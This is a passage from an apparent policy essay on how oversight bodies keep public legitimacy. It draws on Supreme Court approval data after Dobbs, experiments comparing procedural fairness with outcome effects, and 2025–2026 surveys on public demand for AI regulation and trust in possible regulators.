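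The Court's approval rating had begun to fall well before *Dobbs*. Gallup measured it at 58% in 2020 and 49% in July 2021 (The Washington Times, 2021), then at 40% that September, after the Court declined to block a restrictive Texas abortion law. *A decade-long longitudinal survey* (Jessee, Malhotra and Sen, 2022) found that the Court had moved from near the average American's ideological position to well to the right of it after 2020. It also found that people adjust their beliefs about the Court's ideology when its members and rulings change, although many still underestimated how conservative it had become.

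In 2015 the Court infuriated Republicans by legalising same-sex marriage nationwide and upholding a central part of President Obama's health insurance law. Republican approval fell to 18%, according to Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026). Democratic approval fell to a similar level after *Dobbs*. But in Davis and Hitt's surveys the parties differed little in diffuse support after the 2015 rulings, and by July 2016 there was no significant difference. Republicans had also won important cases in those years and could expect to win more. Democrats after 2022, whom Davis and Hitt call "chronic losers" before the Court, faced a majority of six conservative justices appointed for life and suffered further defeats on presidential immunity and the powers of federal agencies.

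Given this comparison, the most convincing explanation for why support stayed down is a losing streak, in which *Dobbs* turned accumulated disappointment into lost loyalty. Gibson similarly argues that the ruling did so much harm because the Court had already moved consistently to the right. But a losing streak can't explain why Republicans, who had been winning, also became disillusioned. In Davis and Hitt's panel, about three-quarters of Republicans gave the Court lower scores for legitimacy in April 2024 than in May 2022, although most of these falls were modest.

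The procedural explanation is harder to test. Clark and colleagues argue that if the leak itself had offended people, Democrats and Republicans should have reacted alike. Because Democrats rated the Court lower and Republicans rated it higher, they conclude that the result mattered more than the breach of confidentiality. That is a reasonable argument about the leak, but it holds only if people judge a breach without regard to who benefits from it. After *Bush v. Gore*, people's views of the justices' motives depended on which side the ruling had favored.

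Democrats had a separate complaint about appointments. In 2016, an election year, Senate Republicans refused a hearing to President Obama's nominee to the Court, but in 2020 they confirmed Justice Amy Coney Barrett just before an election. If these events alone had damaged support for the Court, it should have fallen soon afterwards. However, Gibson's most favorable figure for the Court dates from March 2021, after all three of President Trump's first-term appointees had joined, and in July 2021 Gallup found 51% approval among both Republicans and Democrats. The gap that Davis and Hitt found in September 2020 is evidence that the appointments did some damage by themselves. Perhaps some Democrats resented the appointments at once, and many more only when the new justices began to vote.

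Nobody has isolated the effect of breaking with precedent. The Court overturned a 49-year-old precedent and ended a right in the same ruling. Television coverage would not have helped viewers separate the two, and Clark and colleagues counted more than 36 mentions of *Roe* for each mention of *Dobbs*. No comparable court reached the same result more cautiously, so these studies can't show how much of the anger a better procedure would have prevented.

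For an AI regulator, the most relevant part of this history is one side's repeated losses. A regulator could probably survive withdrawing one popular model. It would be in more danger if every major decision disappointed the same party or group of users, because those people would have no reason to expect better next time. A regulator can't trade one decision for another to keep everyone happy, and it would deserve to lose its reputation for neutrality if it tried. But it can track who loses from its decisions and notice when it is repeatedly the same people.

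### Support in 2025 and 2026

The Court's approval has fallen further since *Dobbs*. The table combines Gallup figures from The Washington Times for 2021, The Washington Times (2022), *Record Party Gaps in Job Approval of Supreme Court, Congress* (Jones and Hogenboom-Jones), and Gallup's report for 2026.

| Gallup poll | All adults approving | Democrats approving | Republican lead over Democrats |
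|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 49% | 51% | 0 points |
| Summer 2022, after *Dobbs* | 43% | 13% | 61 points |
| July 2025 | 39% | 11% | 64 points |
| July 2026 | 33% | 12% | 46 points |

Overall approval of the Court barely changed after *Dobbs*, because higher approval among Republicans offset lower approval among Democrats. By contrast, the record low in July 2026 came from Republicans, whose approval had fallen from 79% to 58% since September 2025. During that period, the Court rejected Trump's tariffs and his order limiting birthright citizenship, but it also gave him more power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. *Supreme Court faces sour American public, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that approval was 34% in September 2026.

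Trust in the judicial branch, which the Supreme Court heads, has also fallen. *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS* (Lotz, 2026) reports that 54% of Americans now have little or no trust in it. Among Democrats, the share with at least a fair amount of trust fell from 58% in 2020 to 23%.

Gallup thinks the rulings against Trump probably reduced Republican support for the Court, but polling by Marquette Law School (2026) makes that less certain. It found a much smaller fall in approval among Republicans, from 81% in September 2025 to 74% in July 2026. Republicans who thought the Court often ruled for Trump were exactly as likely to approve of it as those who thought it rarely did, and Republicans who disapproved of Trump were far less likely to approve of the Court than his supporters were. This pattern would be unlikely if Republicans were simply punishing the Court for ruling against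 the president.

The same poll shows that a few welcome decisions do little to restore support for the Court. Among Democrats, 92% favoured the tariff ruling and 87% favoured the citizenship ruling, yet only 22% approved of the Court. About three-quarters of Democrats thought it often ruled for Trump. Across the whole public, majorities favoured 11 of the 13 decisions in the survey, but 58% said politics was the justices' main motive. People seem to judge the Court by an impression formed over years, which a term of popular decisions changes only slowly.

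Ilya Shapiro argues in City Journal's *Don't Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls* (2026) that the Court's ratings have fallen along with trust in institutions generally, and that Americans still support most of its rulings. A general decline in trust may well have lowered the Court's ratings and might help explain the Republican losses in Davis and Hitt's panel, but it can't explain why the two parties moved sharply in opposite directions within weeks of the leak.

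Approval and trust polls don't show how much diffuse support remains. Davis and Hitt's series runs to December 2024, when support among Republicans was roughly back to its early-2010s level and support among Democrats seemed to have stopped falling. Polls on reforming the Court offer a rough indication for 2026. *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines* (Conway, 2026) reports that 79% of adults favour limiting the justices' terms and 53% favour adding justices. In the same survey, 43% approved of the Court, so at least a fifth of the public must both approve of it and want term limits, which makes wanting them a poor sign of disloyalty. Adding justices, which a narrow majority now supports, would be a more direct way to change what the Court decides. Even so, Davis and Hitt expect that the Court's remaining support will probably be enough to prevent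 reform.

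## How much a fair procedure adds when people dislike the decision

Unlike the studies of *Dobbs*, experiments can measure how much a better procedure softens the reaction to an unwelcome decision. Researchers tell some people that a decision went their way and others that it didn't, vary how the authority reached it, and ask everyone how willing they are to accept it.

### A worked example

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to withdraw a popular AI model. It can either publish its evidence and hear from users first, or decide in private. This table gives invented scores for average acceptance, from 0 to 100.

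| | Fair procedure | Unfair procedure |
|---|---|---|
| People who got the result they wanted | 80 | 74 |
| People who got a result they didn't want | 48 | 36 |

Four quantities follow from these scores:

- The outcome effect is the average gain from getting the wanted result. Winners average 77 and losers 42, so it is 35 points.
- The procedure effect is the average gain from a fair procedure. Acceptance averages 64 with the fair procedure and 55 with the unfair one, so it is 9 points.
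- The cushion is the gain from fairness among losers alone, which is 48 − 36 = 12 points.
- The interaction is the cushion minus the same gain among winners. Winners gain 6 points, so the interaction is 12 − 6 = 6. If it were zero, the cushion would simply equal the procedure effect.

A fair procedure's effect on losers matters most after a contested decision, because winners rarely need persuading. The fair procedure raised acceptance among losers by a third, but still left it 26 points below acceptance among winners who had the *unfair* procedure. The effect seems much larger in the first comparison than in the second, and some of the disagreement among researchers is about which one to make.

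### Experiments in Sweden

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) make the most thorough attempt to fill in such a table with real numbers. In 2009 they looked through 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. The rest of the 500 relied on people's opinions of how fair a procedure was, so they are open to Gibson's objection to Tyler's work on courts, that people may call a procedure fair because they already like the authority or the result.

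The team ran 27 main experiments and one further check. Eighteen of the 27 were vignette experiments, surveys in which people read randomly varied descriptions of a case and then judge it. In a typical one, participants first said whether they would support a ban on religious symbols in local schools. They then read that expert administrators, elected politicians or citizens voting in a referendum had imposed or rejected the ban. Finally, they rated how fair the decision-making was and how willing they were to "accept and comply with" the decision.

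The other nine experiments took place in school classes and involved real money. Each class received about $290 on average and had to either donate it to Doctors Without Borders or keep it for a party. The pupils stated their preferences, and the researchers then settled the choice by a randomly assigned procedure, such as a direct vote or a decision by experts.

The researchers analysed the answers with a model of how procedures and results lead to acceptance. A procedure can make the decision-making seem fairer, which may make people more willing to accept the decision. Getting the result they wanted can also make the decision-making seem fairer to people, and it can raise acceptance directly. The table shows the estimates from two of the experiments, on a scale from 0 to 1.

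| Effect | Religious symbols: referendum instead of experts (312 adults) | Ban on begging: referendum instead of local council (1,001 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Referendum on perceived fairness | 0.285 | 0.123 |
| Wanted result on perceived fairness | 0.196 | 0.258 |
| Perceived fairness on acceptance | 0.378 | 0.467 |
| Referendum on acceptance, directly | −0.011 | −0.034 |
| Wanted result on acceptance, directly | 0.323 | 0.295 |
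| **Total effect of the referendum on acceptance** | **0.097** | **0.024** |
| **Total effect of the wanted result on acceptance** | **0.397** | **0.416** |

In the religious symbols experiment, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285. Multiplying that by the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance (0.378) gives a gain in acceptance of about 0.108, which a small negative direct effect reduces to 0.097. Getting the wanted result raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which added 0.074 to acceptance, and it also had a direct effect of 0.323, for a total of 0.397. People noticed the procedure and cared about it, but it changed their acceptance much less than the result did.

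Across the 27 experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues' estimates have a simple average of 0.33 for the effect of getting the wanted result and 0.04 for the effect of the procedure. That gap is much wider than the researchers' own description, which is that the outcome effect is consistently about twice the procedure effect. The total effect of the procedure was statistically significant in only seven experiments. Some of the procedural changes were minor, such as open instead of secret voting, which lowers the average. But the procedure effect still averages only 0.06 in the 15 experiments that compared a direct vote with decisions by experts or representatives, even though the researchers think a direct vote is probably the most effective procedure a government has for winning acceptance.

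An AI regulator will hardly ever hold a referendum, so its situation is closer to a classroom experiment in which experts decided how to use a sum of money and only some of the 118 pupils could discuss the choice beforehand. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015, an effect that could easily be due to chance. Getting the result they wanted raised pupils' acceptance by 0.177.

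Blatant unfairness made more difference in another experiment, with 210 pupils. After some classes had voted, the researchers forced a second vote to help the losing side. Pupils whose vote went ahead without interference were more willing to accept the decision, by 0.135, while the effect of the outcome was 0.249. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that rigging a procedure would hurt a regulator more than improving an already decent one would help.

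The classroom experiments also suggest that surveys exaggerate the outcome effect, which averaged 0.39 in the vignette experiments but only 0.21 in the classrooms. The topic doesn't seem to explain the difference. When pupils only imagined choosing between charity and a party, the outcome effect was above 0.5, but in the matching experiments with real money it was between 0.16 and 0.26. The imagined versions had only about 60 pupils each, so the exact difference is uncertain. But Ståhl, Vermunt and Ellemers (2008), in *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions*, cite earlier research which also found that people asked to predict their reaction to a decision overestimate how much the outcome will sway them. The effect of procedures was no larger with real money, though, so the outcome still mattered more in the classrooms.

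### Winning makes a procedure seem fairer

In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got the result they wanted rated the procedure as significantly fairer. In the experiment on begging, the result changed perceived fairness about twice as much as the choice between a referendum and a council decision did. Winners and losers disagreed about identical procedures, much as Americans disagreed about the justices' motives after *Bush v. Gore*. A public survey that asks whether the procedure was fair after a contested decision will partly measure whether people liked the decision.

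*Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) describes two survey experiments with the general population that varied whether people had any influence over a decision and whether it went their way. People found a decision much more acceptable when they got what they wanted, while having influence generally made no difference. Arnesen had expected both to matter and each to change the effect of the other. Arnesen takes the results as support for the idea of "stealth democracy", in which citizens would rather be involved as little as possible.

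People who dislike a decision may also doubt that they had any real influence on it. *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2016) found that politicians can make an unwelcome decision easier to accept by listening and explaining themselves, but that the people who lose rarely believe anyone listened. A regulator could therefore run an excellent hearing and get little credit for it from the people whose acceptance it most needs.

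### What losers gain from participation

Werner and Marien (2020) argue in *Process vs. Outcome?* that researchers have been using the wrong standard. Studies often treat a participatory procedure as a failure if losers remain less satisfied than winners, a test that hardly any procedure could pass. A government choosing how to decide something needs to know whether losers would be more satisfied than under its usual procedure, and the cushion is the size of that difference.

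The analysis covered twelve experiments with 5,352 people in total. In three new ones, participants in the Netherlands watched a short cartoon about a decision in their town. One cartoon was about a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees, and the others were about whether to fund, or to cut, police officers or social workers. In some versions, the mayor and councillors decided. In others, 40 residents chosen by lot discussed the plans for a day, and the town did what most of them preferred. The other nine experiments reused data from the Swedish team.

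Participation raised perceived fairness in all twelve. Among losers, the gains mostly lie between 0.09 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* The Dutch results are especially useful for a body that regulates products with millions of users, because the study participants did not attend the residents' meeting themselves. Participation by people like them seems to have been enough. But the residents also made the decision, whereas a regulator that consults the public normally makes the decision itself.

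These gains are in perceived fairness rather than acceptance, which explains how two teams drew such different conclusions from much of the same data. The begging experiment appears in both analyses, so it allows a rough estimate of how much a fair procedure raises acceptance among losers. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.20 among losers and 0.06 among winners. If perceived fairness increased acceptance among losers at the same rate as among everyone else (0.467), their acceptance would rise by about 0.09. Subtracting the referendum's small negative direct effect leaves about 0.06. On the 100-point scale of the worked example, that is a gain of 6 points, compared with an outcome effect of 42.

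### Rating the authority instead of the decision

Acceptance of one decision may be the wrong thing to measure, since an authority also needs people's support afterwards. Magalhães and Abril, in *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, used the Swedish design but asked people about the authority. In 2017, they asked 939 Portuguese voters to imagine their mayor choosing between restoring neglected historic buildings and making public buildings accessible to disabled people. The mayor always chose accessibility, so anyone who had preferred restoration didn't get the project they wanted.

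The experiment varied one aspect of the procedure at a time. The table shows each aspect's effect on satisfaction with the city council, alongside the effect of getting the preferred result. The figures are standardised, so the two columns are comparable.

| Fair version | Unfair version | Effect of the fair version | Effect of the wanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public meeting where citizens could speak | A closed meeting of the executive | 0.42 | 0.20 |
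| Advice from independent experts | Advice only from the mayor's own party | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Documents published before the decision | Documents released afterwards, on request | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Fairness mattered about twice as much as the result, the reverse of the Swedish finding. Fairness also mattered more than the result for whether people said they would vote for the mayor, although the difference was smaller for public meetings.

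The change of question is probably only one reason. The researchers point out that both projects were good for society. Someone who wanted the old buildings restored would be unlikely to be furious about a wheelchair ramp, but people could be very angry if an AI model they rely on at work were withdrawn. The unfair procedures were also plainly bad, while the Swedish experiments mostly compared procedures that many people would consider decent. The participants, whom the researchers recruited through social networks and email, did not represent the Portuguese public.

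Satisfaction with the council is also a form of specific support. The study didn't measure whether anyone would take powers away from the council, so its results can't show that fair procedures build diffuse support.

### When the decision is a matter of right and wrong

Some people object to a decision because it leaves them worse off, and others because they think it is morally wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that procedures matter little to people with a strong moral conviction about the result. Learning that officials held a hearing first gives someone who believes a decision is wrong in itself no reason to change her mind.

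This could mean that a fair procedure makes only some of an oversight body's critics more willing to accept its decisions. In the earlier example of the withdrawn chemistry model, the student might accept the decision more readily if the regulator heard from students and explained the danger, but her uncle would object just as much even if the hearing were perfect. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that strong moral convictions increase the effect of outcomes on the Supreme Court's perceived legitimacy, which fits Gibson's explanation of the damage from *Dobbs*.

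Jaime Napier and Tyler disputed Skitka's theory in 2008, arguing that people with strong moral convictions still care about fair treatment. An issue may not have to be moral to weaken the effect of a fair procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues describe survey experiments by Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist on environmental risks in Switzerland and the United States, in which experts made the decision with or without hearing from the public. When the issue was important to people, the procedure made no difference to whether they supported the decision-makers' efforts.

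AI regulation is probably not a moral issue for most users yet, but a particular decision could become one. For example, a ban on AI companions might strike some people as an attack on their closest relationship and others as overdue protection for children. A fair hearing would probably do less to win acceptance for a decision like that than for a rule on how companies must document their tests.

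### When the authority belongs to the other side

People also react differently to a fair procedure if they expect the authority to favour somebody else. Ståhl and colleagues tested this with 128 Swedish students, who imagined working in the Blue department of a company. A manager from the Red department had to give an attractive job either to them or to a Red employee. Some students read that the manager often favoured Red staff and others that the manager never did. The experiment also varied who got the job and whether the candidates could argue their case.

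Being allowed to speak raised acceptance of the decision from 5.94 to 6.61 on a seven-point scale when the manager had a reputation for being unbiased. It didn't help when the manager had a reputation for bias. Acceptance was then 6.44 for people who couldn't speak and 6.00 for those who could, a difference that could be due to chance.

A second experiment put another 128 students in the situation instead of asking them to imagine it. They worked on a computer task for a possible bonus and believed a supervisor with a different way of thinking would choose who received it. The researchers decided the outcome in advance, so it was again the same for students who could speak and those who couldn't. With an unbiased supervisor, the chance to give an opinion reduced students' intention to protest from 4.36 to 2.95. With a biased supervisor, their intention to protest barely changed, from 3.83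 to 3.63. The difference seems to come from how people interpret the invitation to speak, since it made students more satisfied with their treatment only when they thought the supervisor was unbiased.

These figures average winners and losers together, so they don't directly measure how much a fair procedure helps when people dislike the decision. Each combination of conditions also had only about 16 students. Even so, the same pattern appeared in an imagined office and in a laboratory, and it makes sense because there is little point in arguing your case to someone who has already decided against you.

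People can see an oversight body as belonging to the other side because of its country, party connections or links to industry. If the European Commission wanted to restrict a model, the model's American customers might see the Commission as a foreign rival of American companies. Inviting them to comment would do little good until they had some reason to think the Commission was unbiased. Ståhl and colleagues recommend giving people explicit and truthful evidence that an authority is unbiased. An AI regulator could, for example, publish how it treated domestic and foreign developers with similar test results.

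### Facebook posts and expert panels

Most of these experiments concern town councils, schools or managers. Pan and colleagues studied decisions about whether a technology company should remove something that people want to see, which are closer to AI regulation. They showed 93 American Facebook users real posts that an earlier group had strongly disagreed about, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove it or leave it up. They told each participant that one decision came from a paid contractor, one from an algorithm, one from a panel of experts and one from a jury of ordinary users, though none of these had decided anything.

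After each decision, participants answered five questions, including whether they trusted the decision-maker and whether Facebook should keep using it. The researchers added the answers into a legitimacy score with a 20-point range. Expert panels scored highest, 1.8 points above algorithms and 1.7 above juries. Their lead over contractors was smaller and not statistically clear. The researchers had predicted that juries would score highest because juries are independent and democratic. One participant asked, "what are the experts experts in?", but many valued the experts' training.

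Agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it. Going from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement raised the legitimacy score by about 7.4 points, and one step on the five-point agreement scale added about as much as replacing an algorithm with an expert panel. The panel's advantage was about the same whether or not people agreed with the decision.

Using divisive posts probably made agreement with the decision matter more than it would in routine moderation. But an AI oversight body doesn't need help getting people to accept its routine decisions, and the decisions that threaten its public support are likely to be divisive too. Its technical experts may make the public slightly more willing to accept its decisions, but not enough to make up for strong disagreement.

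### Whether the studies conflict

The table shows the main results. The studies use different scales, so the useful comparison is between the two effects within each row.

| Study | What people rated | Procedures compared | Procedure effect | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esaiasson and colleagues, ban on begging | Acceptance of the decision | Referendum or council | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Werner and Marien, same experiment | Fairness of the procedure | Referendum or council | 0.12 | 0.26 |
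| Ståhl and colleagues, office scenario | Acceptance of the decision | Chance to speak or none | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ståhl and colleagues, office scenario | Respect for and trust in the manager | Chance to speak or none | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Magalhães and Abril | Satisfaction with the council | Public or closed meeting | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Pan and colleagues | Mixed legitimacy score | Expert panel or algorithm | 1.8 | 7.4 |

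Much of the apparent conflict comes from asking different questions. The two rows on begging cover the same people and decision, but the procedure affected perceived fairness much more than acceptance. In the office scenario, which measured both acceptance and opinions of the authority, the chance to speak raised respect for and trust in the manager by about a point, even when the manager had a reputation for bias, but on average it had almost no effect on acceptance. Ståhl and colleagues suggest that people infer an authority's values from its procedures, while their acceptance depends more on what they stand to gain or lose. Another possible reason is that students' acceptance was around 6 out of 7 in every condition, which left little room for it to rise.

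The choice of question can't explain everything, however. The Facebook study asked about the decision-maker as well as the decision, and agreement with the decision still mattered far more than the process. Results were similar when its five questions were analyzed separately, including the question of whether Facebook should keep using the process. Participants knew almost nothing about these panels and juries apart from a short description and one decision. People will know similarly little about a new AI regulator, so its first few controversial decisions may affect its support more than similar decisions would affect support for an older institution.

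The studies also differ in how much people stood to lose. In the Portuguese survey, the losers gave up a building project that they might have liked slightly better, while the Swedish experiment on begging concerned one of the most heated issues in national politics. Fair procedures probably appear to have the largest effect when the stakes are low and they are compared with blatantly unfair ones. An unpopular decision by a competent AI regulator would have high stakes for some users, and the regulator's ordinary procedures would presumably be decent already. The small Swedish effects are therefore the safer guide to how many opponents the regulator could persuade to accept the decision.

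An AI oversight body depends less on users accepting a decision than on the decision's opponents still letting it make the next one, because the public affects its future mainly through politicians. The evidence that fair procedures make opponents willing to do that is more encouraging, but there is less of it, and it comes from questions people answered minutes after a single decision. Esaiasson and colleagues think that fair arrangements may build trust in authorities over time even if they can't persuade people to accept a particular policy. None of these experiments followed people through repeated decisions they disliked, which seem to have done the Supreme Court the most harm.

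None of these experiments tested the effect of performance either. Participants who read that a council had banned begging never learned whether the ban worked, so the experiments can't show whether a regulator could win over the users of a withdrawn model by proving that the withdrawal prevented harm.

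## What the public knows, wants and trusts before an AI oversight body acts

People in the fairness experiments judged mayors, councils and managers, all familiar authorities. Few people have dealt with an AI oversight body, so the public's first reaction to one will depend largely on what people already think about AI, the government and technology companies. Surveys up to late 2026 show that most people want rules for AI but don't agree on who should make or enforce them.

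### Growing demand for rules

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more, as did even 57% of people who said they love the technology. Democratic pollsters founded Navigator, which also publishes advice on political messaging, but its politics probably don't explain the result. In the Fox News poll, which a Democratic and a Republican firm run jointly, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

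This demand is not new, but it does seem to be growing. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 56% of American voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not. The table combines Navigator's figures with those from two American sources, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) and *AI Toplines* (2026), and one British source, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

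| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7%, December 2025 | 21%, October 2026 |
| Mandatory safeguards are better than no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 73%, January 2025 | 78%, June 2026 |
| Laws and regulation would make me more comfortable with AI (Ada Lovelace Institute) | 62%, published 2023 | 72%, published 2025 |

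The third row is the weakest evidence of a trend because the 2025 question described a rule requiring a government oversight board to certify each model before release, while the 2026 question left out the board and was put only to likely voters. The second row shows the largest change, some of which may be a reaction to the year's AI incidents. Even so, three times as many Americans chose the cost of living as a top issue.

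The strength of the demand also depends on how pollsters describe the alternative. Gallup found that 80% of American adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% would put speed first. But in an international survey by Ipsos and Google, 58% chose advances in science and medicine over "protecting industries through regulation", according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

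Hearing the case against a policy probably lowers support too. In June 2026, 84% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents agreed, without being shown an opposing view, that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. Among people who had read arguments on both sides, 59% supported government testing of models before release and 23% opposed it. These are different policies, so the arguments may not account for the whole gap. But a contested decision will attract opposing arguments, so the lower figure is a better guide to how much support a body can expect.

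### Safety matters more to people than who regulates

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to find out which features of AI regulation people value most. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options with randomly varied features, with 14,239 adults in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals about AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

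- The objective was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation.
- The regulation would apply at either the national or the international level.

People chose proposals for safety about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred government to firms and international to national regulation, but each of those gaps was about a quarter as large. In roughly 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same objective, so it couldn't influence the choice. In the other pairs, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time, which is a clear preference, though many people still chose innovation.

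The results varied by country. The table's second column gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Need for regulation | Objective | Who develops it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
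| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | 5.59 | No statistically clear preference | Government | National |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to regulation by companies because their states are less well equipped to govern complex technology. They also think people in China and the United States are less keen on international rules because those countries lead in AI. Across all seven countries, people had no clear preference between government and companies as regulators of AI in the workplace, but they preferred government for policing and warfare.

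The experiment behind the 12-point gap compared an aim with two institutional forms, so the gap isn't evidence that the public cares more about outcomes than procedures. No proposal mentioned a hearing, published reasons or an appeal, and a government authority can be fair or unfair. Safety was the regulation's aim, and respondents didn't learn whether the regulation had made anyone safer, so the experiment didn't test performance either. Respondents also weren't asked to accept a decision they disliked. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that regulation in line with public preferences is more likely to keep public trust and last politically, which is plausible but goes beyond their data.

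A much smaller survey, by Hermanns and colleagues, comes closer to comparing procedures with results. It asked 292 people in the European Union and the United States what they expect from AI regulation. The European participants put more weight on precaution and fairness, and the Americans on competence and performance. Knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and social position affected people's views more than where they lived did. Most importantly, people tended to want particular combinations of fairness and effectiveness instead of trading one for the other. The sample is too small for the difference between Europeans and Americans to be more than suggestive, and people's general expectations of a regulator may not predict how they will react when it takes something away from them.

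### No agreement on whom to trust

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that the research organisation RAND conducted in March and April 2025. The survey shows that wanting oversight and choosing an overseer can be very different matters. Asked to rate on a ten-point scale how important it is to have a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a score of 6 or more, and 48% gave the maximum.

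The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". The other options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between countries, a partnership between government and business, and "no oversight necessary".

Sargent and colleagues interpret this answer as having no opinion. Their data offer some support for that, because people who cared less about American leadership in AI were more likely to give this answer, and they may have been less interested in the subject. But the list had no separate "don't know" option, so a person who distrusted every organisation on it would have given the same answer as a person who had never thought about the subject. An oversight body would need to distinguish the two, because the undecided person might come to trust a body that explained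 itself, while the distrustful one might take the explanation for public relations.

Among people who chose an organisation, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. People who rated monitoring as more important were more likely to choose the partnership between countries. Each extra point on the ten-point scale was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing it over "none of the above".

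These answers are weaker evidence about oversight than the paper suggests, because managing and operating a system is a different job from overseeing it. Most people would want a power company to run a nuclear plant and a separate inspector to check it. People who trust a partnership to run advanced AI may still want a federal regulator to oversee that partnership, but we can't tell from the survey whether they do.

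In October 2026, Navigator asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the AI industry were chosen by 48%, and a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, by 33%. AI companies got 21%, as did an international organisation such as one run by the United Nations, and 17% trusted none of the options. Because people could choose three, the 48% may include many for whom independent experts were a second or third choice.

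Other American polls put different groups first. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which the technology industry narrowly led. The table compares these results.

| Poll | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | Technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | Technology industry 54%, federal government 51%, state governments 39% |
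| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Who should set and check safety standards? | Federal government 62%, companies 24%, not sure 14% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Whom do you most trust to regulate AI? (up to three) | Independent experts 48%, new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international organisation 21% |

Some of these seemingly conflicting results are compatible, since a voter can think that companies have a great deal of responsibility for making their products safe and also want someone else to check them. In the 2023 Axios poll, 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. But support for the federal government also varies a good deal with whether the question mentions Congress, an agency or the government in general. People with firm loyalties would probably give more consistent answers.

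Support for an independent regulator also depends on the question. In Britain, 89% of people supported one with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. But Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from an international study, found that people typically preferred regulation by their national government, or by government and industry together, to an independent AI regulator. More people will choose an independent regulator over no regulator than over a government they already know.

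### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Most oversight bodies belong to a government, so a new one will probably inherit some of that government's reputation, good or bad. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, which Stanford HAI reproduces, an average of 54% of respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 81% in Singapore, 55% in Spain, 49% in Germany, 42% in France, 39% in Great Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of the 30.

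The Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 25 countries that year and found more trust among Americans. Stanford HAI reports that 44% of them trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The 13-point difference between the two surveys, which used different wording and samples, is a reason not to rely on either figure alone. In both surveys, fewer than half of Americans expressed trust.

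Pew also found that a median of 53% across the 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU, almost as many as trusted their own government. American users may therefore be less suspicious of the European Commission than one might expect given that it is foreign, at least until it restricts an American model. Within the EU, Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting of its ability to regulate AI, and Greeks and Italians among the least, so the same AI Office decision would reach audiences with very different levels of trust in the EU.

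People in Britain seem to doubt the government's motives in regulating AI. In Ada Lovelace Institute polling reported by TechRound, 84% feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when making AI rules. Tyler's work on fair procedures suggests that such suspicion is damaging. The UK's AI Security Institute relies on cooperation with the same companies, and people who already expect favouritism could easily mistake ordinary technical work for it.

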